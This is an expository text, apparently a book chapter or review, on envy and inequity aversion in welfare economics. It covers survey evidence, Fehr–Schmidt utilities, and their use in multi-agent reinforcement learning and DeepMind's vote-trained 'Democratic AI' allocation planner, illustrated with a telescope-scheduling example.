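Manski objects to choosing welfare functions that are remote from what people want. He argues that a democratic planner should try to express the population's values, which include views about distribution. He sees nothing in the idea of individual utility that restricts it to selfish concerns. Some people may want to satisfy principles of justice, while others may want more inequality or even discrimination against certain groups. He holds that utilitarian planning can in principle include all of these preferences.

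Counting every preference would spare economists and software designers from deciding which preferences are respectable. But it would also count the kinds of preferences that led others to propose filters. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that the presence of a small minority upsets them. The sum of utilities may then favor removing the minority. Manski doesn't resolve this problem, because he limits his analysis to preferences for equity.

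In his formal examples, utility has two parts, one for a person's own interests and one for equity in the population, such as how equal people's opportunities are. α fits neither part well, because it concerns equality but only in relation to Tom's own position. If Tom would also leave another observatory's spare hours unused, he has a view about equity. Harsanyi's argument gives no reason to ignore that view, since Tom could hold it without any ill will towards Ana. The system could then weigh it against the other astronomers' views, including the view that an idle telescope helps nobody.

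## A survey on redistribution driven by envy

If a planner should count the preferences people actually have, as Manski argues, then what people think about envy matters. In mid-2016, Matthew Weinzierl asked about 750 people in the United States to judge a case in which envy makes a richer society less happy. He recruited them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so they weren't a representative sample.

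Respondents compared two situations for two people, F and G. They saw the money first and then a score for each person's well-being.

| | Money (F, G) | Well-being (F, G) | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 5,000 and 10,000 | 120 and 160 | 280 |
| Situation 2 | 6,000 and 16,000 | 110 and 166 | 276 |

(Weinzierl's paper prints the totals as 180 and 176, but the individual scores add up to 280 and 276. The difference is four points either way.)

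Both people have more money in Situation 2, but F's well-being is lower because the gap is wider. A government could get from Situation 2 to Situation 1 by destroying 7,000, and anyone who judges only by total well-being should want it to. Weinzierl had respondents calculate the changes themselves and retry any they got wrong. In the basic version, 54 percent still preferred Situation 2.

### Seven versions

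Each respondent saw one of seven versions, chosen at random.

| Version | Preferred Situation 2 |
|---|---|
| Basic | 54% |
| Situation 1 exists, and a policy would move to 2 | 41% |
| Situation 2 exists, and a policy would move to 1 | 59% |
| Respondents choose before and after seeing well-being | 70% before, 56% after |
| Total well-being is higher in Situation 2 | 73% |
| An explanation says that G's money lowers F's well-being | 55% |
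| The explanation calls this envy | 63% |

Each version had roughly 107 respondents, so each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points, and the 54 percent could easily be a minority in a larger sample. Weinzierl wrote in 2017 that about half of respondents reject redistribution driven by envy, but Weinzierl (2018), in *Welfarism's Envy Problem Extends to Popular Judgments*, calls them a majority. The 73 percent doesn't strengthen the case, because Situation 2 also has the higher total in that version.

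Naming envy raised support for Situation 2 by nine points, although the scores stayed the same. Weinzierl takes this as a sign that people apply a principle against accommodating envy. The effect is significant only at the 10 percent level, and if the groups were equal in size, it would reach that level only on a one-sided test. Explaining the same mechanism without the word "envy" made almost no difference. Respondents may have been reacting to the word, and might have judged F more kindly if Weinzierl had called the feeling resentment.

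The way he presented the choice mattered more. When Situation 1 was the starting point, most respondents turned down a policy that would have made both people richer. The 18-point difference between the two policy versions is unlikely to be due to chance. An observatory might likewise get different majorities depending on whether it asked its staff about giving Ana the spare telescope hours or taking them away from her.

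The answers from people who chose twice show that respondents did give F's unhappiness some weight. In the logistic model of choice, the well-being scores moved the group about 70 percent of the way from its initial preference for Situation 2 to indifference. But 30 percent had preferred Situation 1 before they saw any scores, so many who chose it may simply dislike inequality.

Supporters of libertarianism were less likely to move towards Situation 1 after seeing the scores. Weinzierl thinks this fits his account because libertarians generally reject welfare as the basis for policy. The evidence is weak, because libertarianism was the only significant predictor out of ten in a group of 95 people, and ten independent predictors with no effect would still produce at least one significant result 40 percent of the time.

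### The survey in Fehr–Schmidt terms

A learner that knew only the amounts of money could use the Fehr–Schmidt formula to estimate how F and G feel. F's utility is

$$5{,}000 - 5{,}000\,\alpha \quad\text{in Situation 1}, \qquad 6{,}000 - 10{,}000\,\alpha \quad\text{in Situation 2}$$

F is therefore worse off in Situation 2 if α is above 0.2, despite having 1,000 more. At the pooled average of 0.467, F's utility falls from 2,665 to 1,330. G is better off in Situation 2 for any β below 1. The two utilities add up to

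$$15{,}000 - 5{,}000\,(\alpha+\beta) \quad\text{and}\quad 22{,}000 - 10{,}000\,(\alpha+\beta)$$

so Situation 1 has the higher total only if α + β is above 1.4. Even Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 averages add up to only 1.165. A system that added up Fehr–Schmidt utilities at any of the averages reported earlier would therefore choose Situation 2, even though it counted F's envy in full. A system that maximized the lowest utility would choose Situation 1 whenever α was above 0.2.

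Weinzierl's total favors Situation 1 because he used a different utility function:

$$U = a\left(1-\frac{M^{\theta}}{y}\right)$$

Here $y$ is a person's own money, $M$ is the larger of the two amounts, θ measures envy and $a$ sets the scale. Extra money is worth less to someone who already has a lot, so G's additional 6,000 adds only six points. The total is higher in Situation 1 when θ is above about 0.57, and Weinzierl set θ at 0.65. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula every dollar has the same value, so G's gain outweighs any loss to F unless α and β add up to more than 1.4. A designer's assumption about the value of money can decide whether envy justifies levelling down.

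Weinzierl told respondents the totals, so choosing Situation 2 because F's envy seemed too mild to matter would have contradicted what they were told. They may still have distrusted the scores, since it is easier to believe that F has 1,000 more than that F's well-being is 110.

### A planner who can't foresee everything

Weinzierl argues that a rule against accommodating envy could make sense even to a planner who cares only about welfare. The planner can predict some of a policy's effects, but nobody knows how to model others. If policies that accommodate envy have usually done hidden damage, the planner can treat accommodating envy as a warning sign, even without being able to calculate the damage.

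In a simple version, the planner maximizes

$$V - kz$$

where $V$ is the total well-being the planner can predict, $z$ is 1 if the policy accommodates envy and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the usual hidden loss. Situation 1 scores $280-k$ and Situation 2 scores 276, so the planner rejects Situation 1 if $k$ is above four.

Weinzierl's example of a hidden loss is trust. If one generation treats envy as a legitimate reason for policy, people in the next may trust each other less, and everyone may be worse off. No planner can model this well, but a society that has been through it may pass on a principle that discourages envy. Weinzierl compares this to rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules that produce the most welfare overall, since nobody can work out every consequence of each act. Harsanyi also defended rule utilitarianism, but he would ignore Tom's envy even if the planner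 knew every consequence, while Weinzierl's planner counts it and weighs it against a likely hidden loss.

The argument depends on the size of $k$, which Weinzierl doesn't estimate. His respondents' choices are consistent with a concern about hidden damage, but also with a belief that envy is simply a bad reason to redistribute.

Hidden effects could also favor equality. Lobeck and Støstad (2022), in *Inequality Externality Beliefs*, found that 60 percent of 4,371 US respondents thought inequality changes society for the worse, while 15 percent thought it changes society for the better. A planner who treated this as accumulated wisdom would add a penalty for inequality. Tarroux (2019), in *The value of tax progressivity*, asked French respondents to rank tax policies by fairness, first seeing only the final incomes and then also the tax rates. Once they saw the rates, they tended to switch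 to policies that tax the rich more heavily, even though they had ranked the resulting incomes lower. One such policy left the poorest group with 790 euros a month, compared with 1,040 under a policy that taxed the middle group more heavily than the rich. A planner therefore needs some evidence that a popular rule tracks real consequences before adopting it.

### The Pareto argument

Kaplow and Shavell (2001) had raised a general objection to rules of this kind. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, they proved that if a planner's ranking depends on anything besides people's utilities, it will sometimes place one outcome above another that everybody prefers. The proof assumes that the ranking responds continuously to the amount of some good.

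The rule against envy illustrates the proof. Suppose policy A accommodates envy and policy B doesn't, but two people each have a well-being of 140 under both. With $k=5$, the planner scores A at 275 and B at 280. If A improves slightly, so that each person has 141, its score rises only to 277, and the planner still chooses B although both people prefer A. Any ranking that places one of two policies with identical utilities above the other has this problem, because a small enough gain for everyone under the lower-ranked policy won't reverse the ranking.

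Neither choice in the survey violates the Pareto principle, since F is better off in Situation 1 and G is better off in Situation 2. The theorem shows that someone who rejects Situation 1 because of a rule about envy will violate the principle in other cases.

Weinzierl replies that the proof assumes a planner who can foresee everything. The 141 in the example includes only predictable effects. If policy A also takes 2.5 points from each person through lost trust, they end up with 138.5 and would prefer B if they knew about the loss. Kaplow and Shavell accept that a notion of fairness can be a useful proxy when planners can't assess policies directly, so the two sides mainly differ over how often this happens. If the planner later learned to measure trust, it should drop the rule, or it would count the same damage twice.

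Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang objected in 2003 that, without further assumptions, the theorem doesn't rule out using different welfare functions in different societies. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that this was true but irrelevant, because even within a single society, principles of fairness depend on more than utilities. A planner could avoid the problem by deferring to people's preferences whenever everyone agrees, as Chang suggested for filters on preferences. In the example, the planner would choose B while both people were indifferent and switch to A as soon as both gained anything from it, but the continuity condition excludes such a sudden jump.

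### Choices and policy views

Epper, Senn and Fehr compared samples and found that about half of US adults were inequality averse or envious, and so had a positive α. About half of Weinzierl's respondents refused to let envy lower everyone's income. The two samples contained different people, so the results don't show how many Americans have a positive α and also reject it as a reason for policy. If both samples represented the same population, that share could be anywhere from 4 to 50 percent.

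People judge such cases differently when they don't know which position they will occupy. In *Envy, malice and Pareto efficiency*, Beckman, Zheng and colleagues (2002) studied Pareto gains, which make somebody better off and nobody worse off. In some cases, 60 percent of participants who knew their positions opposed such gains. Behind a veil of ignorance, opposition fell to 10 percent overall.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula can explain a drop like this without any change in people's preferences. Someone with an equal chance of being F or G expects half of the total utility, and so prefers Situation 2 unless α + β is above 1.4. The same person would reject Situation 2 if they knew they would be F and their α was above 0.2. Tom could likewise object to Ana's extra hours this month but support a rule that gives spare hours to whoever can use them, because next month his star may be the only one above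 the horizon. This doesn't explain Weinzierl's result, since his respondents knew that average well-being was lower in Situation 2.

Later research suggests that the dislike of being behind does influence policy views. In *Inequality aversion predicts support for public and private redistribution*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2024) measured this dislike in about 9,000 Danes through choices with real money. For example, a participant could take 212 kroner while someone else got 264, or accept 188 each. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a participant would choose the equal split only if α is above 0.46. People with the strongest aversion to being behind were 9.5 to 10 percentage points more likely than those with the weakest to want the government to reduce income differences, after controls for income and many other factors. They were also 5.5 points less likely to give to charity, which would put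 them further behind people with more.

Still, we can infer little about any one person's politics from their α. Fifty-five percent of the sample favored more redistribution, so a difference of ten points means roughly 50 percent support at one end of the scale and 60 percent at the other. The participants also didn't say whether they thought their dislike of being behind was a good reason to tax anyone.

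Support for redistribution seems to depend less on envy than on beliefs about who deserves what. Neerdaels, Blatz and Crusius (2026), in *Politics of Envy?*, ran four studies with 4,171 people in the United States and Germany. In the first, support for redistribution correlated at −0.51 with the belief that people earn their wealth through merit, but at only 0.08 with malicious envy. In an experiment where participants imagined a rich villager, those who read that the villager had become rich through hard work reported less envy and less support for redistribution than those who read nothing about the source of the money. Neerdaels and colleagues conclude that merit beliefs drive support for redistribution and envy doesn't, but in that experiment envy still predicted support after they controlled for whether the villager deserved the money. *Greed, Envy, and Admiration* similarly reports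 that attitudes to taking from the rich depend mainly on how prosocial people think the rich are. Weinzierl didn't tell respondents how G got the money, so their answers might change if they knew.

Most Americans also seem to accept more inequality if the poor gain. In *Trade-offs in Economic Preferences*, Wiwad, Shariff and Kteily had 1,457 US adults vote on hypothetical policies that changed the wealth of the rich and the poor by different percentages. On average, 67 percent supported policies that helped both groups but helped the rich more. Situation 2 is a policy of this kind, and 70 percent of Weinzierl's respondents preferred it when they saw only the money. In the vote, support rose to 87 percent when the poor gained more than the rich, so people without a personal stake still gave equality some weight. Only 13 percent supported policies that made the poor poorer, whatever happened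 to the rich.

Sznycer et al. (2017) found that 14 to 18 percent of respondents in several countries preferred a policy that taxed the rich more but gave the poor less aid, and that envy was the only reliable predictor of this choice. Abstract questions may exaggerate such preferences. Comerford et al. (2023), in *Public preferences to trade off gains in total health for health equality*, found less support for levelling down when respondents considered health care rationing during the COVID-19 pandemic than when they considered an unspecified case.

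A learner should therefore keep people's own choices separate from their views about policy. *E‐learning and health inequality aversion* calls the dislike of inequality involving oneself "comparative" inequality aversion and the dislike of inequality in society "normative". Suppose Tom rejects low ultimatum offers but votes to give spare telescope hours to whoever can use them. If the learner treats his vote as one more choice between payoffs, it will lower its estimate of his α and predict his rejections less accurately. If it ignores the vote and puts his α into the objective, the system may leave the telescope idle for his sake, even though he voted against that.

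## Learning agents rewarded for equality

A designer can penalize a program for having less than others, whether or not people dislike being in that position. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. When several agents share a resource and each is rewarded only for its own gains, they often learn to use it up. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried to prevent this by adding the Fehr–Schmidt penalties to the agents' rewards. This brought the formula into deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses each agent's actions.

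### The formula over time

Fehr and Schmidt compare final payoffs, but agents in a long game collect rewards at different moments. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one a moment later, a comparison at each step would put each of them ahead once, although they have done equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore replace each payoff with a trace, a running total in which older rewards fade:

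$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\,e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $r_j^t$ is agent $j$'s reward at step $t$, γ is the discount factor, which sets how much agents value later rewards, and λ adjusts how quickly the trace fades. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the logistic model of choice.) Agent $i$ learns from the modified reward

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha_i\,d_i^t - \beta_i\,l_i^t$$

where $d_i^t$ is the average amount by which agent $i$'s trace is behind the others' at step $t$, and $l_i^t$ is the average amount by which it is ahead. As in the original formula, both averages cover all the other agents, and a gap in the opposite direction counts as zero.

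Every agent can see every other agent's trace.

An agent is penalized for the same gap at each step until the gap fades, so these parameters aren't comparable with laboratory estimates. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) uses a γ of 0.99 and a λ of 0.9, so a trace keeps 89.1 percent of its value from one step to the next. Summed over time, one apple adds 1/(1 − 0.891), or about 9.2, to the trace of the agent that eats it. In a group of ten with an α of 3, that apple reduces the reward of any agent that stays behind by about three apples' worth. The original formula would need an α of about 27.5 to produce the same loss.

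Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. They found these values by trying different settings, not by measuring people.

### Cleanup and Harvest

The agents played two games in groups of five. In both, they moved around a grid, saw only the area near them, and earned a reward of 1 for each apple they ate.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if an agent removes waste from a separate body of water. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent can't eat while cleaning. Each game starts with so much waste that no apples grow. Clean water is like the common pool in a public goods game.

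In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An empty spot with three or more apples near it has a 5 percent chance of regrowing one at each step. With one apple nearby the chance is 0.5 percent, and with none it is zero. An agent that eats the last apples in a patch therefore leaves a patch where no more apples will grow for anyone.

Agents in both games can also fine each other. A fine reduces the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, so even a weak dislike of being behind can make a fine worthwhile. The ratio is the same as in the cheapest of Zizzo and Oswald's money-burning sessions.

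Selfish agents did badly in both games. The table shows how each kind of inequity aversion changed the collective return, the total reward of all agents after fines.

| Aversion | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| To being ahead (β), in all five agents | Large increase | Small increase |
| To being behind (α) | No improvement | Much larger increase, even with one such agent in five |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by removing waste, which lets apples grow for the others to eat. In the successful groups, two of the five agents cleaned regularly. The penalty for being behind, weighted by α, gives agents a reason to fine whoever is eating, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

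Harvest requires agents to hold back instead. β, the weight on the penalty for being ahead, helps little because that penalty depends on where the apples are, which changes quickly. α works better because when an agent eats too fast and pulls ahead, another agent that minds being behind immediately fines it, so over-eaters learn to slow down.

Timing seems to be an important part of the explanation. The damage from over-eating appears long after the eating, so agents have trouble connecting the two, whereas the gap in rewards appears immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequality penalties, the benefit disappeared for β in Cleanup and for α in Harvest.

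Both methods have drawbacks. The fines in Harvest destroyed so much reward that Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient. Agents with a high β avoid these losses, but selfish agents can exploit them, so most of the group must share the aversion.

### When being ahead doesn't mean taking too much

α helps in Harvest because the agents that are ahead have usually been over-eating. Hughes and colleagues also tested it in a small game without that connection. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and one room has twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples can press a button that removes all the apples left in the other room. Selfish agents have no reason to press it and didn't, but agents with an aversion to being behind did. Nobody was depleting anything, so the button only levelled down.

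Demir and colleagues modified Harvest so that five agents earn 0.5 per apple and five earn 1.5, which means the first group falls behind even if everyone behaves the same way. An agent can also remove another from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. With the Fehr–Schmidt penalties, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Under a different method that also rewards equal shares, low-reward agents seem to have targeted high-reward ones because removing them narrowed the gap.

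Demir and colleagues propose comparing each agent's trace with its own range so far:

$$\text{position in own range} = \frac{\text{current trace} - \text{lowest trace so far}}{\text{highest trace so far} - \text{lowest trace so far}}$$

Under this measure, two agents that are both doing as well as they ever have count as equal, even if one earns three times as much. Both types of agent learned to cooperate when it was used. However, Demir and colleagues also varied the penalty weights by type and had agents rely on information from nearby agents, so the results don't show how much the new measure contributed.

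A measure of this kind would favor giving Ana the spare telescope hours. If Tom can use at most ten hours and Ana can use twenty, giving her the spare hours puts both at their maximum, and Tom's penalty disappears. But the measure would also hide an unfair limit. If Tom's maximum were ten only because the observatory had never let him book more, he would still count as Ana's equal.

### Mixed results since 2018

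α can help agents coordinate even if they can't punish each other. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, had two agents repeatedly choose between a large and a small reward. If both went for the same one, neither got anything. The fair solution is to take turns, and agents with an α of 0.5 and a β of zero learned to do so sooner than selfish agents. The penalty compared the sums of each agent's last two rewards, so a pair that took turns had no gap. Some pairs collided forever, which is also perfectly equal, although they may simply have needed more training.

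Results are less consistent in larger games. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) used a newer learning algorithm to train the same kind of agent as Hughes and colleagues. The table shows the average collective return.

| Game | Number of agents | Selfish | Inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 3 | 373 | 820 |
| Cleanup | 5 | 248 | 964 |
| Cleanup | 7 | 313 | 345 |
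| Harvest | 7 | 211 | −1,935 |

The best settings in preliminary runs of Cleanup with three and seven agents had an α of zero, so any gains there came from β alone. This fits the 2018 results.

The Harvest result did not carry over. The agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other, and the average loss equaled about 38 fines per game. The 95 percent interval is ±4,576, so a few disastrous runs probably account for most of the loss. Hughes and colleagues used smaller groups and a different algorithm, so their finding may still hold for their setup, but a designer can't assume that α will protect a shared resource in a different one.

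β can also cause waste. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. With a strong penalty for being ahead, Mohamed and colleagues' agents stopped eating and harvested nothing. In another version, the agents estimated each other's rewards and took into account what each was likely to earn next. In groups of five, this raised the collective return from 964 to 1,353 and the poorest agent's return from 96 to 252. When agents could see only part of the map, however, the version that looked ahead earned nothing in Cleanup.

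Inequity aversion may also be the wrong motive for some of these problems. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) compared several motives in pairs of agents. The table shows the pair's total reward per step.

| What each agent's reward reflects | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Its own reward minus inequality penalties | 0.14 | 0.43 |
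| The pair's average reward | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| A mix of altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.72 |

Inequity aversion made the division of rewards in Cleanup more equal but hardly increased the total, and in Harvest inequity-averse agents did worse than selfish ones. The Harvest figures come from a single random seed, and a pair of agents is a poor test of whether one agent can police a group. Still, in both games, agents that put a positive value on each other's rewards did better than agents that only disliked unequal rewards.

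### Inferring the weights

All these researchers chose α and β for their agents, but Dizaji (2024), in *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching*, inferred them from agents' rewards. Six agents in a simulated economy gather materials, trade, build houses and pay taxes to a planner. Their rewards contain no inequality penalties. After training, Dizaji searched for the α between 0 and 5 and the β between 0 and 1 that best fit each agent's rewards.

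Like an ultimatum game, this procedure can't produce a negative α. It also models an agent's current reward as its trace minus the two penalties. If the agent's earlier rewards were positive, its trace is larger than its current reward, and the penalties must account for the difference. The fit can therefore assign inequity aversion to an agent that is indifferent to everyone else. Dizaji ran each setting once and calls the results tentative.

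Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead estimated a weight from human data. Using data from 40 participants, they calculated how much more a participant's happiness fell after a partner's loss when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the risky choice. They used this difference, 1.118, as the weight on a penalty for agents whose gambles left a partner with less than expected. The weight represents guilt about causing harm, not the aversion to inequality that α and β measure. The agents then chose the safe option 45.9 percent of the time, close to the 48.4 percent for people. But the standard error of the weight was 7.39, so the human data are also consistent with no guilt, and the close match may be luck.

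### A motive for agents and an objective for allocators

Hughes and colleagues judge their agents by the apples they eat, the fines they incur, how long the apples last and how equal the returns are. These measures exclude the penalties α imposes for being behind. When α helped in Harvest, it did so by leading agents to fine over-eaters, so more apples survived. This is an instrumental reason to give an agent an α. It doesn't imply that a more equal distribution is better because it satisfies agents that mind being behind. If a limit on eating preserved the apples without any fines, the group would have a higher collective return, and the designer would no longer need α.

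An allocator that adds up utilities treats α very differently, because it counts each penalty as a loss. Suppose a designer copied the successful values, an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, into the telescope scheduler. Giving Ana the spare hours would then produce a total utility of

$$(20-0.5)+(10-50) = -20.5$$

compared with 20 for an idle telescope. The scheduler would waste the hours because of a number that researchers chose for its effect on apple-eating programs.

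The observatory might still find such a motive useful. Suppose each astronomer had a software agent that booked time on a shared instrument, and heavy use wore the instrument out. An agent whose reward dropped when it fell behind the others could discourage them from overbooking, much as people who punish free riders do. The observatory could judge the arrangement by how many observations the astronomers completed. Ana's use of her spare hours doesn't wear anything out or take time from anyone, so an agent that fined her for it would only reduce the number of completed observations.

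## Allocation rules learned from votes and judgments

The observatory could let its astronomers vote on schedules and train a system to find the schedule that would win. Researchers at DeepMind call this approach Democratic AI. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to divide money in a small economic game in whatever way the players would vote for.

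### The investment game

In this public goods game, four players decide each round how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The head player gets 10 coins, and the three tail players each get the same amount, from 2 to 10 depending on the group. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule then divides it among the players.

Koster and colleagues started with three rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule bases each player's share on the fraction of their coins they contributed, so a player who gives two coins out of four gets as much as one who gives five out of ten.

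Suppose the tail players have 4 coins each and contribute all of them, while the head player contributes 5 out of 10. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins. The table shows the payouts and each player's total at the end of the round, including any coins they kept.

| Rule | Payout: head | Payout: each tail | Final: head | Final: each tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
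| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player would have earned more by keeping all 10 coins. In the experiment, tail players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but head players didn't increase their contributions and gave less when the others were poorer. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one.

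A rule could divide the fund in any proportions but had to distribute all of it. The planner therefore couldn't directly waste the resource, as leaving the telescope idle would, though it could shrink the fund by discouraging people from contributing.

### A planner that wins votes

The planner needed far more practice than real people could give it, so the researchers trained neural networks on about 4,000 sets of pilot data to imitate how people contribute. These simulated players also voted. If a player with $e$ coins per round receives total payouts of $y_A$ under rule A and $y_B$ under rule B, the probability of a vote for A is

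$$P(\text{vote for A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(y_A-y_B)/e}}$$

where the $e$ at the base of the exponent is the usual mathematical constant. This is the logistic model of choice with λ set to 1.4. The planner adjusted its rule to win as many votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other candidates in a simulated tournament.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which one to play again for money. The chance of playing a rule again equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

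| Rival | Votes for the planner's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Planner trained on rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The rational players in the fourth row were simulations that learned to maximize their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, the planner trained on them gave most of the payout to the tail players. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. The human referees were 61 former players who had up to an hour of training and earned £2 for each vote they won. They were less willing than the planner to give the head player a low payout, and they didn't reward tail players enough for contributing a large share of their small endowments.

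The planner's rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one because it bases payouts on the fraction of their endowment that players contribute. But players who contribute less than about half of their coins get almost nothing back. A head player has to contribute about five coins to get a worthwhile payout, while a tail player with two coins has to contribute only one.

The planner's rule narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule overall, but its share of the vote varied widely with the players' endowments. In the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, it won 64.5 percent of votes when everyone had 10 coins, but only 43.5 percent when the tail players had 2. The published paper combines the 2-coin condition with the next most unequal one, which gives 47.4 percent and no reliable difference between the rules.

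### What the votes could contain

The planner's rule favors players who start with less. The simulated voters vote only on their own payouts, so their α is zero and the planner can't have learned this from an aversion to being behind. Self-interest is enough to explain the pattern, because tail players outnumber the head player three to one. The voting formula also divides each player's payout by their endowment. If a tail player with 2 coins and a head player with 10 are equally undecided, giving the tail player an extra coin adds about five times as many expected votes as giving it to the head player.

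A planner can also produce fairly equal outcomes without votes. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), a follow-up on a different game, the planner maximized the players' total return. It found a redistributive rule under which people made roughly equal gains, and it temporarily gave less to those who didn't reciprocate. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) applies this kind of planner to networks of simulated individuals, where it again influences cooperation only through how it divides resources.

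Real voters may well mind being behind, but their votes give little information about it. Suppose each tail player ends up with $t$ coins, the head player has more, and the group has $T$ in total. The head player then has $T-3t$, which puts each tail player $T-4t$ behind. A tail player's Fehr–Schmidt utility is

$$U = t-\frac{\alpha}{3}(T-4t) = \left(1+\frac{4\alpha}{3}\right)t-\frac{\alpha}{3}\,T$$

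If two rules produce the same total, the tail player prefers the one that pays them more, whatever their α. A higher α only magnifies the difference between the rules, and a learner could mistake this effect for a higher λ. In the example with 27.2 coins, a selfish tail player, an envious one and one who believes payouts should reflect effort would all vote for the liberal egalitarian rule.

Votes can reveal α when the totals differ, because an envious tail player might give up a slightly higher payout to stop the head player from gaining much more. Holding their own earnings constant, α should therefore make tail players less likely to vote for an allocation rule as the group's total under it rises. Koster and colleagues included total contributions in their regressions, and the effect was negative against three of the four rivals they analyzed but never significant. This is a weak test,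 because they pooled tail players with head players, for whom a positive β would have the opposite effect. Regressions that added the Gini coefficient or other players' payouts fit less well. A player's own payout relative to endowment was the only variable that predicted votes against every rival.

After voting, the players also answered questions about the two rules. By far the best predictor of a player's vote was which rule they thought would be better for them personally, but their answers about fairness also predicted votes. The researchers conclude that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". Some players may have been justifying a choice they had already made when they answered.

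With equal endowments, the voting formula underpredicted support for the planner's rule. Simulated voters gave it 51.9 percent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, while people gave it 64.5 percent. Free riders in these groups could still get ahead by keeping their coins. People may have liked that the planner's rule punishes free riders, or they may have disliked ending up behind them.

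Training on more votes of this kind wouldn't show why players voted as they did, since the objective counts a vote the same way whatever its reason. A better experiment would keep the tail players' own payouts fixed, as Engelmann and Strobel did for their choosers, and compare the tail players' votes with spectators' choices.

### Small losses and large majorities

Votes also don't measure how strongly people prefer an option. Suppose 51 astronomers have ten hours each, and only Ana can use ten spare hours. With the average values of α and β that Nunnari and Pozzi report, giving her those hours raises her utility by 6.69 and lowers each colleague's by 0.09. A system that maximized total utility would give her the hours. If everyone voted for the option that gave them higher utility, she would lose by 50 votes to 1.

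Random error makes this result less extreme but does not reverse it. With a λ of 1.4 and utility measured in hours, Ana's expected share of the vote is about 48 percent. If her colleagues' α were zero, they would vote at random, and her own vote would bring her expected share to 51 percent. Even a very small α can therefore decide the outcome when many voters have it.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. In the telescope example, such a protection would have to cover Ana, who has the most hours, so a rule that protected only people with few hours wouldn't help her.

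### Learning a policy maker's welfare function

A designer could instead learn from the judgments of someone who decides for others. Pardeshi and colleagues assume that a policy maker ranks outcomes by a weighted power mean of people's utilities:

$$M(u) = \left(\sum_i w_i\,u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility of person $i$, which must be positive, $w_i$ is that person's weight, and the weights sum to 1. The lower $p$ is, the more priority the policy maker gives to people with low utility. At $p=1$ the formula is an ordinary weighted average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity only the lowest utility counts.

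For example, suppose the policy maker gives two people equal weight and compares utilities of 3 and 1 with utilities of 2 and 2. The outcomes tie at $p=1$. At $p=0$, the first scores about 1.73 and the second scores 2, so the policy maker prefers the equal one.

The learner has to recover $p$, and the weights if it doesn't know them, from numerical scores for each outcome or from choices between pairs of outcomes. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that if the weights are known, the number of scores needed doesn't grow with the size of the population, and the number of choices grows only with its logarithm. If the learner has to estimate the weights as well, the number needed grows slightly faster than the population. The method tolerates some errors in the judgments.

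They tested it on the estimated utilities of 18 people involved with a food donation charity. They picked a value of $p$ and a set of weights, simulated noisy judgments from them, and checked whether the algorithm could recover both. It was more accurate with more data and less noise. When it learned from choices, its estimates of $p$ were less stable for a negative value than for a positive one, so a strongly egalitarian policy maker may be harder to identify. Because the judgments were simulated, the test shows that the method can work, but not what real policy makers value.

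*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) suggests asking which social welfare function any given policy optimizes. This would be hard to answer for the Democratic AI rule, which gives almost nothing to people who contribute little, even if they are poor. A welfare function that depends only on utilities could justify this as an incentive to contribute, but not as a punishment that free riders deserve.

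### Utilities that already contain envy

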